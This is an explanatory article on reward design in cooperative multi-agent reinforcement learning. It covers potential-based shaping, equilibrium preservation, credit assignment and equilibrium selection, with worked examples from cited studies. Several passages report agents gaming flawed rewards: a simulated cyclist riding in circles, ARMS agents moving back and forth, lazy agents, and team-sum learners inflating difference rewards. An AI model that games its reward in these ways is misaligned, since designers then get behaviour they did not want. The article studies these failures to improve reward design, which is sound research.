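# Reward design for cooperative multi-agent learning: what the known guarantees allow and rule out

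## Team rewards and the kinds of guarantee a designer can ask for

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at the same time on a shared task. Researchers have applied it to driving, voltage control in power grids, robot swarms and, more recently, teams of language models. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, trains every language-model agent in a team on one collective signal.

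Reward design means deciding what reward each agent receives. The obvious choice is to give every agent the team's score, but that score is often a poor training signal because it arrives late and doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards or divide the score among the agents. Either change can alter what the team learns to do. Several theorems limit this effect, but they guarantee quite different things.

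### A two-agent task

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses a small game, based on an earlier one by Craig Boutilier, that is enough to define the terms. Two agents each have two actions, a and b, and choose simultaneously. In the start state, only the first agent's choice matters. One of its actions takes the pair to a safe state, where they collect 9 whatever they do next. The other takes them to a risky state, where they collect 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't.

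This is a stochastic game: several agents act at once, their joint action moves a shared state, and each agent receives its own reward. Formally the game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy πᵢ assigns to each state a probability for each of agent i's actions. The agent's discounted return is the expected value of

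Rᵢ(step 0) + γ Rᵢ(step 1) + γ² Rᵢ(step 2) + …

so a smaller γ makes late rewards count for less. (In the small game γ is 1 and timing makes no difference.) Write Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for this return, where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. The return depends on those policies too, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing only its own policy, so that Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′. Discounted stochastic games with finitely many states and actions always have at least one Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces this result to two papers from 1964. Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria in their game: both agents choose *a* in the risky state, both choose *b* there, or the first agent takes the safe route. Choosing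 different actions in the risky state is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could go to the safe state and get 9 instead of −10.

The safe route is an equilibrium only as long as the partner's choice in the risky state is unpredictable, with neither action more than 95% likely. Suppose the partner plays a there with probability p. If the first agent enters the risky state and also plays a, its expected reward is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which beats the safe route's 9 only when p is above 0.95. The partner is normally this unpredictable early in training, when agents act nearly at random. The two agents can therefore settle on 9 when they could have collected 10, even though their interests are identical.

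### Who receives what, and the two credit problems

The task reward, G, is the team-level score that the designer cares about. A local reward depends only on one agent's situation and action. The agent reward is the signal an agent trains on, which may be G, a local reward, or a mixture of the two.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with football. Players who care only about winning share a task reward, and a player will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player is also paid for each goal they score, they may prefer to shoot. The payments still roughly encourage winning, but they no longer do if the opposing manager offers a larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal.

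Local rewards can speed up learning, though. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) compares summed and separate rewards under the same learning algorithm in Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents gather food and may have to lift an item together. Agents trained on the sum converged in both scenarios tested. Separate rewards could make learning faster, especially with many agents, but could also leave the team stuck in poor behaviour when the task called for cooperation.

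Learning from the summed reward is slow because each agent's signal includes noise from its teammates' successes and failures. Le and Ta roughly estimate the effect of this noise by leaving out of each agent's update any teammates' rewards that its action cannot yet have affected. This lowers their upper bound on the number of samples needed by a factor of up to N, the number of agents, when the agents hardly interact, but by almost nothing when every agent immediately affects every other.

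The noise comes from two separate credit assignment problems, which Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, calls temporal and structural. The temporal problem is to identify which action earned the reward. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a simulated cyclist that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and falls over. The punishment comes after the last turn, but an earlier turn may have caused the fall, and some of the turns may have helped.

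Structural credit is about which agent earned the reward. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward. Du and colleagues note that some agents may then stop contributing, which is called the lazy agent problem. *COSAC* (2026) describes the attribution of a shared reward as underdetermined. For example, a team score of 10 fits a split of five and five just as well as a split of ten and zero. Many tasks pose both problems together. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a long battle where the only result is a win or a loss.

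### Why extra rewards are risky

When a score comes late, designers usually reward steps towards it. The standard example of how this can go wrong is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. Randløv reports that the agent learned to balance without a bonus, from punishment for falling, after about 500 falls on average. In their first experiments with riding to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus when it headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

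Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of that name, shows the failure with simple arithmetic. The bicycle moves along a row of positions, with a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can exceed any fixed goal reward by going back and forth forever. Klassen fixes this by subtracting 3 for each step back, so that a round trip totals −2, as it did before the bonus. Potential-based shaping uses this idea, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged.

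A designer can reward an event that doesn't help the task. In a team, the designer can also reward a useful event but credit the wrong agent. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found both faults in the built-in bonuses of Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup. The simulator gives a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that matches no order. It also gives a reward of 3 to the cook who puts an ingredient into the pot. In one layout, a counter divides the kitchen and one cook has to hand the ingredients across to the other, but the cook who supplies them gets no part of that bonus.

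### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

*Equilibrium preservation* means that the game with the changed rewards has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Devlin and Kudenko proved it for potential-based shaping in stochastic games. The two-agent task therefore has the same equilibria with or without shaping, but a shaped team may well settle on a different one from an unshaped team. The theorem allows shaping to move the team from the outcome worth 10 to the outcome worth 9. Potential-based shaping also preserves undesirable equilibria. If the footballers already receive money for each goal, the selfish equilibria remain after shaping.

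An agent's reward is *aligned*, or factored, if it rises exactly when a change in that agent's action raises the team's score, G, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Giving every agent G as its reward satisfies this by definition. Difference rewards, which give an agent G minus what the team would have scored without it, aim to keep the alignment and remove some of the noise. Alignment makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium, but other outcomes can be equilibria too. When the first agent takes the safe route and its partner is unpredictable, neither can raise the team's score alone, so aligned rewards give neither a reason to change its action.

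How bad can those remaining equilibria be? The *price of anarchy* answers with a ratio, the task reward at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable, taken over a whole class of games. In the two-agent task no equilibrium can be worth less than 9, because the first agent can always secure 9 by itself, so for this one game the ratio is 0.9. Change the safe reward from 9 to 1 and the same reasoning gives 0.1, although both agents still receive the team's score and nothing else. A useful bound therefore has to come from restrictions on the class of games, since alignment alone does not supply one. (Garrido-Merchán writes the ratio the other way up, as 10/9, so that larger is worse.)

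*Decomposition* holds if the team has completed its task whenever each agent has completed its own local task. Designers seek this guarantee with reward machines, which are finite-state machines that take high-level events as input and give rewards based on progress through the task. In the small game, the local tasks could be "enter the risky state and play a" for the first agent and "play a there" for the second. If both agents succeed, the team gets its reward of 10. But if both tasks are loosened to "play either action there", both agents can succeed while the team loses 10.

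None of the four guarantees implies that learning will converge. Devlin and Kudenko state that whether the group reaches an equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm and is "outside of this proof". If the other agents' policies stayed fixed, each agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem. While the others learn, that problem keeps changing, and the usual convergence proofs no longer apply. Garrido-Merchán also cites an impossibility theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003), which shows that when each agent knows only its own payoffs and keeps no memory, no fixed deterministic learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

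Alignment helps somewhat here. A game is a potential game if a single function of the joint action tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. This function differs from the potential in potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to each state. In a finite potential game, agents that switch one at a time, always to a strictly better action, must eventually stop at an equilibrium. That argument does not cover agents that all update at once from noisy samples, so the designer needs a further theorem about their learning rule. Garrido-Merchán lists one for independent policy gradient, in which each agent follows the gradient of its own return, in the sequential version of potential games.

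The guarantees also do not cover learning speed. Devlin and Kudenko point out that a poorly chosen potential makes even a single agent take longer to find its optimal policy, and in a team it can lead to a worse equilibrium.

Finally, all four guarantees take the original game or its task reward as given. If G leaves out something the designer cares about, they can all hold while the team scores highly on G but behaves in ways the designer doesn't want.

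### One team sum, or a separate reward for each agent

How much the division of rewards among agents matters depends on the learner. A team-sum learner trains every agent on the total reward, while an agent-specific learner trains each agent on its own rewards. In practice, the two often differ in the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training. Du and colleagues note that a single critic is enough for a common team reward, whereas private rewards call for one critic per agent.

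In Overcooked, the designer can give the whole bonus of 3 for filling the pot to the cook at the pot, or give 1.5 to each cook. The total is 3 either way, so a team-sum learner learns the same thing. Urgun and Gungor used an agent-specific learner, in which each cook received half the task reward plus its own bonuses. The pair learned to cooperate when they shared each bonus equally, but not when only the acting cook received it. This result comes from one learner in one simulated kitchen, but it shows that allocation alone can determine whether agents learn to cooperate.

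Team-sum learners are not necessarily worse. Many handle structural credit in the learning algorithm rather than in the reward, and some don't attempt it. *Avalon-M1* cites results on StarCraft benchmarks in which agents with shared parameters, trained on the team reward alone, matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution.

Which guarantees hold also depends on the learner. Suppose each agent i receives a potential-based bonus γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), where Φᵢ assigns a number to each state. The bonuses sum to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the sum of the agents' potentials, so the total is still potential-based and a team-sum learner can use it safely. Difference rewards are not safe in this way. Over n agents, they sum to nG minus one counterfactual term per agent, which is the score the team would have had without that agent. An agent cannot influence its own counterfactual term, but it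 can influence those of its teammates. A team-sum learner can therefore increase the total by lowering these counterfactual terms, even if G stays the same or falls.

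## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the equilibria unchanged

A shaping reward, F, is a reward that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. At each step the agent then receives the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the learner's discount factor. Klassen's repair of the bicycle bonus follows this rule, with γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 per position.

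Ng, Harada and Russell proved the basic theorem for Markov decision processes, which are stochastic games with only one agent: a policy is optimal under the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal under R alone. This holds for any potential that is a function of the state, even one that is a very poor estimate of the states' values.

### Why the extra payments cancel

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an episode passes through three states with potentials 2, 5 and 0. The shaping reward for the first step is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The shaping reward for the second is 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 because it comes one step later. The total is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, which is minus the potential of the starting state. If the designer changes the middle potential from 5 to 50, the two shaping rewards become 43 and −50, and the discounted total is still 43 − 45 = −2.

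The middle potential drops out because the agent receives it on entering the state and pays it back on leaving. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The sum telescopes because each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential 0. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

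Shaping therefore lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount. With a starting potential of 2, a policy that earned 12 now earns 10, and a policy that earned 7 now earns 5. The cancellation happens along every sequence of states, so expected returns also fall by this amount when the outcome depends on chance.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just the identity of the best one. It also preserves the gaps in return between them. Klassen concludes that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum. For example, a policy within 1 point of the best shaped return is also within 1 point of the best task return.

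A second proof, which Klassen sets out, works state by state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E denotes the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

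This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

A good choice for Φ(s) is the best return the agent can expect from s. Under the equation, each optimal action then has an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them.

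For example, Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. An agent heading for the goal gains roughly 0.8 cells per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. A cell ten moves from the goal has a potential of −12.5. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps for the whole journey, multiplied by the share of subgoals remaining.

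### From one agent to many

In a team, each agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same by considering one agent at a time. Hold the policies of all the others fixed. Whatever agent i does, shaping lowers its return by Φᵢ(s₀). The equilibrium condition for agent i therefore becomes

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

which is true exactly when the original condition is true. Agent i's shaping reward does not enter the other agents' rewards or change how joint actions move the state, so their conditions stay as they were. The equilibria are the same whether the designer shapes one agent, several or all of them.

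In the two-agent task from the previous section, suppose the start state has a potential of 4 for the first agent and 7 for the second, the end states have potential 0, and the states in between have any potentials. The outcomes 10, 9 and −10 become 6, 5 and −14 for the first agent and 3, 2 and −17 for the second. The agents no longer receive equal rewards, but each still gains or loses the same amount by switching actions. The first agent still prefers the risky state only if its partner plays *a* with a probability p above 0.95, because the 4 subtracted from both sides of 20p − 14 > 5 cancels.

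Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reached the same result by extending the Bellman argument to many players. They give each player a separate potential and show that player i's equilibrium value falls by Φᵢ(s) in every state s. Their theorem covers general-sum games, in which the players' interests may coincide, conflict or partly overlap, so the guarantee doesn't require a common team reward.

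Potential-based shaping preserves each agent's best responses to any fixed behaviour by the others, even outside equilibrium. It also preserves approximate equilibria. If no agent can gain more than 0.1 by changing its policy under the original rewards, none can under the shaped rewards.

Potential-based shaping also works for very large populations. A mean field game models infinitely many interchangeable agents, each responding to the population's distribution μ over states rather than to particular individuals. In equilibrium, the agents' common policy is a best response to the population's distribution over time, and everyone following that policy produces that distribution.

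*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets the potential g depend on both the agent's state s and the population distribution μ. With no discounting and a fixed number of steps, the shaping reward is g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ). One agent among infinitely many cannot alter μ, so the proof holds the path of μ fixed and applies the Bellman argument to a single agent. A designer could, for instance, give crowded areas a lower potential without changing the equilibria. Chen and colleagues wanted to infer rewards from observed behaviour, which the invariance makes harder because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

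### What "necessary" means

Lu and colleagues show that a bonus on moves between states must be potential-based to guarantee unchanged equilibria in all games. For any other bonus of this kind, they construct a game in which the bonus changes the equilibrium.

The game has three states. In s₁, the first agent can move straight to the final state s₃ or make a detour through s₂. The other agents' actions have no effect. With a potential-based bonus and a potential of 0 in s₃, both routes bring the same total bonus, −Φ(s₁). With a bonus of another form, the totals can differ. Write Δ for the detour's total bonus minus the direct route's:

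Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

The bonus adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct route. Lu and colleagues set the task reward for the direct move to Δ/2 and all other task rewards to 0. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original game, and the detour is better by Δ/2 with the bonus. If Δ is negative, both preferences reverse.

For example, suppose the bonus is 3 for entering s₂ and 0 otherwise, so Δ is 3, and the direct move earns a task reward of 1.5. Without the bonus, the agent goes straight to s₃ because 1.5 is greater than 0, but with the bonus it makes the detour because 3 is greater than 1.5.

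If the direct move in this example earned 5 instead of 1.5, the agent would compare 5 with 3 and still go straight to s₃, so the same bonus would do no harm. The theorem therefore means that every bonus of another form fails in at least one game, but not necessarily in every game. Ng, Harada and Russell similarly note that in the single-agent case, other changes to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

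A designer who doesn't know how the game's states and rewards work can rely only on potential-based shaping, but this knowledge makes other reward changes possible. For single agents, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A simple example that goes beyond potential-based shaping is lowering the reward for an action that the agent would avoid anyway.

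Chen and colleagues also state a necessity result for mean field games, but they prove less than they state. In their example, every agent starts in the centre, moves left or right, and then loses an amount equal to the share of the population on its side. The equilibrium is an even split. They then add a penalty of 1 for choosing left. At an even split, an agent now loses 1.5 by going left and 0.5 by going right, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium. This shows only that one particular bonus can change the equilibria, whereas Lu and colleagues show how to construct a counterexample for any bonus that is not potential-based.

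### Rewards that only keep the ranking

A designer can also replace the task reward with one that is easier to learn from. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) calls two reward functions total-order equivalent if they rank all trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order by discounted return. It proves that such rewards have the same optimal policies for a single agent, provided that each action in each state always leads to the same next state.

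In a deterministic environment, the value of an action is the return of the best trajectory that begins with it. Two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way give the same best trajectory, and therefore the same best action.

This argument fails when outcomes are random, because a ranking of returns does not include the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one action gives a return of 4 for certain, and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better, since it averages 5. A new reward that changes the 4 to a 6 keeps the ranking of returns but makes the certain option better. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the gaps between returns from the same starting state as well as their order.

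In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) extend the theorem to several agents using the same argument as Devlin and Kudenko. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem. If the old and new rewards rank all trajectories in that problem the same way, agent i's best responses stay the same. If this holds for every agent and for all fixed policies of the others, the equilibria also stay the same.

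The proof requires each agent to face a deterministic problem, which rules out both chance in the environment and teammates who randomise. In the two-agent task, changing only the safe reward, from 9 to 1, preserves the ranking of outcomes but can change the equilibria. If the second agent plays *a* in the risky state with probability 0.6, the first agent expects 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2 from entering and also playing *a*. When the safe reward is 9, the first agent stays on the safe route and the pair is in equilibrium. When it is 1, the first agent does better by leaving. The guarantee therefore covers equilibria in which nobody randomises but can fail for the others, whereas potential-based shaping preserves both kinds.

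The ARMS result is compatible with necessity, even though the difference between the new reward and the old one is usually not potential-based. Lu and colleagues fix a bonus and then look for a game in which it fails, whereas Abboud and Gal fix the game and require the new reward to match its ranking. In the three-state game, the bonus of 3 keeps the ranking when the direct move earns 5 and reverses it when the direct move earns 1.5. The bonus fails only in the second case, where total-order equivalence also fails. Determinism does not explain why the two results are compatible, since the three-state game is itself deterministic.

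In practice, ARMS only approximates the condition. It alternates between training a neural network to produce rewards that rank pairs of recorded trajectory segments as the task reward does and training the agents on those rewards. Abboud and Gal tested the method on agents that had to reach a series of goals on a grid without blocking each other. Each segment was 16 steps long, but in most experiments the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some segments contained no reward by which to rank them.

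The agents nevertheless collected far more task reward than those without ARMS. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms tested, the total was about 2,156, compared with 1,307 for a potential based on distance and 1,213 for no shaping. But the 16 ARMS agents together reached only about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. They received task reward for entering the next cell on the route to a goal, and had learned to collect it by moving back and forth. With more exploration during training, they reached about eight goals per episode. Goal counts are reported only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether the other agents reached more. Even so, the ARMS results show that a new reward can follow the task reward closely and reproduce its flaws.

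### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Q-learning is a common learning method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The size of the correction is a fixed fraction of the error:

error = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with some table of estimates. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with the same table, with Φ(s) added to the estimates for each state s. If both go through the same sequence of experiences, they make exactly the same corrections to their estimates.

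With the earlier values of γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 and 5 for the first two states, suppose the task reward is 0. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives a shaping reward of 2.5, so its error is 2.5. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 2 and 5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Both learners raise their estimate by the same amount, so the gap between their tables remains Φ(s). By induction, the same holds at every later step.

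The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses by comparing estimates. This holds whether the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, does so but occasionally tries a random action, or picks actions with probabilities based on the differences between estimates. In each case, the two learners choose their next action with the same probabilities. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping rewards and putting the potentials into the starting table. Starting estimates are much harder to set in a neural network, so shaping remains useful there. The equivalence holds only if the potentials stay the same throughout training.

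The equivalence also explains why a sensible potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, the best achievable return from each state. Optimal actions then earned 0 and all others earned less. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

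When every estimate starts at 1, even the best action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try all the alternatives before it can tell them apart. If the estimates start at −1 instead, a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it. To address this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. With γ = 0.9, a constant of −10 adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward for each ordinary step. This can make the rewards better match the starting estimates without changing which of these states have the higher potential. However, steps into an end state receive a different adjustment, which can draw the agent towards ending the episode or keep it away from the goal.

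Devlin and Kudenko extend Wiewiora's proof to several agents that each run their own Q-learning. They add the other agents' actions and rewards to each recorded experience, and the induction still holds. A shaped agent therefore affects its teammates in the same way as an unshaped agent with higher starting estimates. Those estimates affect what every agent experiences early in training. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work by Michael Wellman and Junling Hu in which the outcome of joint learning depended heavily on the agents' initial beliefs.

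## Which equilibrium the team reaches

A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same return, so if shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, the agent does equally well by learning any of them. A team's equilibria can differ widely in value, so a team can still reach a poor one even if shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

Garrido-Merchán accepts viewing a team with a common reward as one agent when a central planner can pick the best joint action, but not when the agents learn separately, because each then controls only its own part of the joint action. When there are several equilibria, the question of which one these separate learners reach is called equilibrium selection.

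### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the same reward. They play it over and over:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises: (a0, b0), with a reward of 11, and (a1, b1), with a reward of 7. If only one agent switches away from (a1, b1), the reward falls to 6 at most. The pair (a2, b2) is not an equilibrium, because the second agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b1.

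Early in training, each agent's partner acts almost at random, so a0 earns −6.3 on average, a1 earns −7.7 and a2 earns 3.7. The second agent likewise does best with b2. In the run that Claus and Boutilier plot, the agents begin with (a2, b2). The second agent then discovers b1, the first responds with a1, and they stay at that pair, which earns 7. Both agents would have to change actions to earn 11. If the second agent mixes b0 and b1, the first does best with a0 only when b0 is played more than about 77% of the time.

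Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learners in repeated games of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium, provided that they keep trying every action while exploration and the learning rate decline suitably. Their theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is the best one. Letting agents observe each other's actions and learn a value for every joint action did not help much, because they still chose by averaging over what their partner had done so far. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar failure with newer methods. Over 50 runs each, agents with separate critics and agents with a critic that considered everyone's actions both settled on the pair of third actions.

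A second game from Claus and Boutilier shows that which equilibrium the agents reach also depends on the rewards for action pairs that are not equilibria. The agents earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. They receive a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other pairs earn 0. The three equilibria and their values are the same whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 100, though, the agents almost always end up at the equilibrium worth 2, and the smaller the penalty, the more often they reach one worth 10.

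Potential-based shaping cannot remove the poor equilibrium from a one-shot game like the climbing game. The agents choose in a single state, s, and the game then ends in a state with potential 0, so every joint action brings the same bonus, γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s). With a potential of 4, payoffs of 11, 7 and −30 become 7, 3 and −34. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as raising every starting estimate by 4. Higher estimates may make the agents readier to try untested actions, but they don't indicate which action is better. A potential over states can favour one joint action over another only if the two lead to different states before the game ends.

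### The coordination game

The two-agent task from the first section has such states, and Devlin and Kudenko used it to test how far a potential can steer a team. They number the start state s1, the risky state s2 and the safe state s3. The risky state leads to s4 (+10) or s5 (−10), and the safe state leads to s6 (+9).

Their good potential gives s1, s2 and s4 the values 5, 10 and 15, and all other states 0. The bad potential moves the 15 from s4 to s5, which encourages the agents to choose different actions. A third design, which is not potential-based, adds rewards of 5, 10 and 30 for entering s1, s2 and s5 and never subtracts them later. The table lists the extra rewards on each route, assuming the episode ends with a potential of 0. It omits the third design's reward of 5 for s1, which is the same on every route.

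| Route | Task reward | Good potential | Bad potential | Not potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s4 (match) | 10 | 5, 5, −15 | 5, −10, 0 | 10 |
| s1, s2, s5 (mismatch) | −10 | 5, −10, 0 | 5, 5, −15 | 10, 30 |
| s1, s3, s6 (safe) | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 | 0 |

Under either potential, the extra rewards add up to −5 on every route, as the preservation proof requires. The potentials differ in when the agents receive these rewards.

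Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Unshaped agents reached the outcome worth 10 in 72% of cases. The good potential raised this to 100%, and the bad one lowered it to 0%. Agents with the bad potential took the safe route, which is an equilibrium of the original game. They did not learn to mismatch, even though s5 had the highest potential.

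Wiewiora's equivalence suggests why. Agents with the bad potential behave as if they expected 15 from s5 and nothing from s4, so at first they abandon matching actions. By the time they have learned that s5 is bad, their estimate of s2 is low and the first agent prefers the safe route. The pair then visits s2 only when the first agent explores, so they get little practice at coordinating there. Continued exploration also makes it harder to return to s2, because entering s2 is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 95% predictable, and a partner that picks one of its two actions at random in 10% of steps is exactly 95% predictable.

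The badly shaped agents also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents. A designer who looked only at learning speed would have preferred the bad potential to no shaping. Agents with the good potential were more likely to play optimally after 2,000 episodes than unshaped agents ever were.

Under the third design, the agents learned to mismatch every time, which loses 10 under the original reward. With the bonus included, matching is worth 20, mismatching 30 and the safe route 9, so mismatching is an equilibrium of the changed game, though not of the original.

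These potentials are extreme cases, since the good one is highest at the state the designer wants the team to reach. In a larger task, the designer rarely knows that state in advance.

### Football and flag collecting

In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) tested three shaping schemes in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football drill in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. The schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on specific roles. Shaping could shorten learning and change the team's final performance. Both effects are consistent with shaping leaving the set of equilibria unchanged.

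*Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016) shows what happens when the agents' potentials conflict. Devlin and Kudenko placed two agents in a grid of seven rooms with six flags. Once both agents had reached the exit, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected, up to 600. The discount factor was 0.99, so collecting flags slowly reduced their discounted reward. Each agent saw only its own position and the flags it had picked up.

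The potentials came from a planning program that listed the steps for each agent. An agent's potential rose with every step completed, reaching 600 at the last. For a joint plan, the program divided the flags between the agents, but for individual plans it treated each agent as if it were alone, so each agent's plan included all six flags.

Over 30 repeats, every kind of shaping beat no shaping. Agents with a joint plan consistently learned to collect all six flags efficiently. Agents with individual plans typically learned an uneven split, in which one walked straight to the exit and the other collected everything. These agents still earned the full 600, but later, so it was discounted more.

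Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies for the conflicting plans:

- A competitive reward made the idle agent collect flags, but the pair no longer collected all six. This remedy replaces the task reward, so the preservation theorem does not apply to it.
- Starting all estimates at 600 instead of 0 made the agents explore more. Those with individual plans sometimes found the efficient division of labour, though a significant gap to the joint plan remained. With 12 flags, learning took so long that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.
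- Shorter plans of four or five flags each overlapped less and led to better final performance when estimates started at 0. Producing them, however, takes some of the coordination that individual plans were meant to avoid.

Adding a third agent made the conflict easier to resolve. The new agent started in the middle of the 12-flag grid, so fewer flags were equally close to two agents, and the team learned to divide the flags even with individual plans. On average, agents with individual plans did about as well as in the two-agent version, whereas agents without shaping did significantly worse. The harm from conflicting potentials therefore depends on the layout of the task as well as on the potentials.

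### Steering through the learning rule

Many current methods adjust a policy directly by following the gradient of its return. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves that in a common-reward game every strict equilibrium, one where any change by a single agent lowers the return, is a local optimum for such learners. Potential-based shaping preserves the differences in return between policies, so a strict equilibrium stays strict and the team can still get stuck there.

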